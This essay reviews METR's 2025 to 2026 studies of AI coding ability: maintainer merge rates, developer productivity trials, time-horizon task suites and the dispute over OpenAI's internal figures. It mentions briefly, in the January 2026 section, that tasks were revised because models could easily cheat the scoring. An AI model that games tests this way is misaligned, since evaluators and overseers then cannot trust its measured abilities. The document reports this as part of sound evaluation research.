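METR left open the possibility that the models could do better work. It had used a basic harness with little tuning, and both projects have stricter standards than much software does. The agents made some progress on documentation and tests, and METR thought these skills might lag behind core programming but improve just as fast. But AI developers may train models mainly on what a program can check, in which case test scores would rise faster than usefulness.

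### What maintainers would accept

The August study was small, and METR's own staff did the judging. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead used judges who decide whether to merge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 PRs by five AI models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the PRs, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

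METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers which changes were human-written. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal, so METR divided the AI merge rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, or 35 points without the adjustment. Many rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others were for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. Maintainers also reviewed AI changes for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only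 one issue.

The results differ from the August study, in which nothing was mergeable, partly because the merge study's jobs were smaller. Human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in August. The models had only one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. A constant gap would hardly affect the doubling time, but if the gap is growing, models are becoming useful more slowly than METR's graph suggests.

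When the trial ran, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which is one reason the slowdown surprised experts. METR says the merge results make the slowdown "perhaps" slightly less surprising.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much longer stretches of work than the tools used in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) gives estimates but describes them as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

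| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The intervals for both new estimates include zero. But the returning developers' interval overlaps the first trial's only between 2% and 9% more time, so something probably changed. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, so their result is not directly comparable with the first trial's.

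The bigger problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

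Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide almost any speed-up from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no speed-up.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Another difficulty was that one participant completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

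METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that newer models seem to speed developers up materially. That claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on what developers told METR, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed.

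### Comparing one model with another

In February, METR listed giving everyone the same task as one alternative. It tried this in a November 2026 pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

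The design avoids both selection problems in the second trial, since nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. But with no group working without AI, the pilot cannot show how much AI sped up either group, so the 1.8 cannot be compared with the 19% slowdown. The pilot shows that a newer model can make people much faster at a task of this kind, where a computer can measure the running time, but it does not test the documentation and code quality that held back the agents of 2025.

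Other work is still hard for the best models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) graded models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

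## 2026: METR's own task suite runs short and is extended

A time horizon can be any number of hours, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. None of its tasks took people more than about 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. During 2025 the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to about five. By the spring of 2026 the best model could solve most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, so METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models, a problem it had criticized in benchmarks.

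### How the estimate loses precision

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than one hour, but nearly all of them are shorter than 12 hours, so the estimate for a model with a horizon of 12 hours or more depends on a few long tasks.

If a suite has 19 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and success falls off with length as in the earlier worked example (β = 0.86), a model with a 30-hour horizon should pass about 12 of them and a model with a 60-hour horizon about 14. Swapping a few tasks for others of the same length could easily change the count by two, so the suite barely distinguishes the two models. If a model passes every task, the formula gives no answer, because a longer horizon always fits the results better.

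The uncertainty is also lopsided, because successes on medium-length tasks rule out a very short horizon, but only failures on long tasks can rule out a very long one.

### January 2026: more tasks and a different doubling time

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon more precise, and the top of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

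However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of 14 in the old suite. It estimated how long the other 26 would take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks across the whole suite had estimated lengths. The human times were therefore least reliable for the long tasks, which mattered most for measuring new models. METR's later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take 4 to 64 hours.

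The new suite also changed the trend.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |

The models had not changed, but the older ones now had shorter horizons and the newer ones longer, which made the line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR had also switched software for running its tests, but when it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the horizons were almost the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

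When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with TH1 alone. The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time much more over two or three years than over seven.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16-hour warning

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation. Its fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

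Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite "nearly saturated". It had 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours (the 31 tasks also include ones rated at exactly eight). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four reliably.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves under other reasonable choices.

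| Choice | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | 14.5 hours |
| With the mistake corrected | 12 hours |
| No task rated longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours (5 to 12) |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours |

Counting every short task as passed lowers the model's 50% horizon by three hours, even though it credits the model with more successes than it had, because failures on easy tasks no longer flatten the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

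The last row depends mostly on four RE-Bench problems in machine learning. Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time, while Opus 4.5 had solved them between 0% and 50% of the time. The problems are public and could have been in Opus 4.6's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

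On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the last model added to the graph. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon, but METR says it lacks the capacity to test every model, so the limits of the task suite may not be the reason.

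The best models outgrew the suite 14 months after METR's first paper, even with the January extension. The same thing happened to a separate suite that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its creators had predicted from data up to April 2026 that this kind of horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, their follow-up post, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already close to saturating the suite. They could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

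### November 2026: tasks of up to 200 hours

Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time. That could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If half the attempts failed, as happened on METR's longer tasks in 2025, the baselines would cost twice as much.

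In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported results on a set of longer, harder tasks (TH2), which has few formal human baselines. The longest tasks are rated at 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. If the estimates are about as noisy as the earlier ones, a task rated at 200 hours might take between 50 and 800 hours.

Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The long-run doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months) is well above that interval, while both recent doubling times from TH1.1 are inside it. These results are the best evidence so far that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 has continued.

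A naive extrapolation from the 27-hour horizon in November 2026 reaches 200 hours, the length of the longest tasks in TH2, in about October 2027. Using either end of the interval for the doubling time moves that date by about four months. A one-month horizon (167 hours) would come slightly earlier. TH2 would presumably lose precision well before the horizon reaches 200 hours, just as TH1.1, which had tasks of up to 30 hours, became unreliable at 16.

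Results from different suites can't simply be joined into one trend. Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February was measured on TH1.1, and November's 27 hours on harder tasks. The two figures therefore aren't reliable evidence that growth slowed to little more than one doubling in nine months, far slower than the reported trend. GPT-5's horizon had already changed by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1. Measuring in hours gives METR a common unit for old and new tasks, which benchmark scores lack, but changing the tasks still shifts the results.

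The same problem makes Cotra's forecasts hard to judge. In March she raised her guess for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. The November figure is much closer to her first guess, but she was forecasting results on tasks like those in TH1.1.

Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense for tasks that take weeks. A team can often benefit from dividing up a month-long software project, but splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless because each step depends on the last. Cotra suspects that many big projects are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some AI agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project need a feel for the whole that written plans don't capture, and dividing up a six-month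 project cleanly might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

### Work that a program cannot easily check

On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. The models did worse on costlier tasks and on tasks that require judgment without fast feedback. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer.

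For one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR, but the article does not define the bar.

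Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### OpenAI's figures and the dispute over real work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its staff's AI agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

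In September, in an earlier report of the same name, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are easier to reconcile because the intern works under human direction, while the 46% counts only unaided successes.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's graph are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses 80% time horizons to compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with two sets of predictions. One set comes from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The other comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

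| Predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index, for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Converted from the index, for the best model on September 1 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Naam extrapolates a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, which implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. METR's measurements do not support that extrapolation. In November METR's *50%* horizon for public models was at most 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it would be at most 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

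Even so, a factor of 27 is a large gap, though it is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Different ways of timing the tasks could explain much of that. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's hours are for staff who know the code, METR would rate the same tasks as several times longer.

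One reply to Naam is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, for instance because a researcher asks for an experiment that cannot work. Impossible tasks reduce the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, making 15% of tasks of every length impossible would reduce these to 6.6 hours and 24 minutes by METR's formula. If 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero. OpenAI's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifteenth of its 50% horizon, which is about what the formula gives if 10% to 15% of tasks are impossible. This match doesn't show that so many tasks were impossible, but the 80% horizon's sensitivity to impossible tasks makes it a poor basis for comparing real work with a suite from which METR has tried to remove broken tasks.

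Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work, so the tasks may have become harder even within the two-to-four-hour range, which would hide some of the improvement.

The success rates themselves suggest fast growth. With the same slope as before (β = 0.86), a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of a given length means the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 in seven months. It therefore doubled about every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6. The slope comes from METR's tasks, but a flatter curve, which OpenAI's low 80% horizon suggests, would mean even faster growth.

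Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. Naam says he can't test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data. A METR study from earlier in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence.

METR's results on its costlier tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures. This more directly supports Naam's point that easily checked tasks make models look more capable than they are in everyday work. Naam acknowledges that METR understands this problem and has been working to improve its tests.
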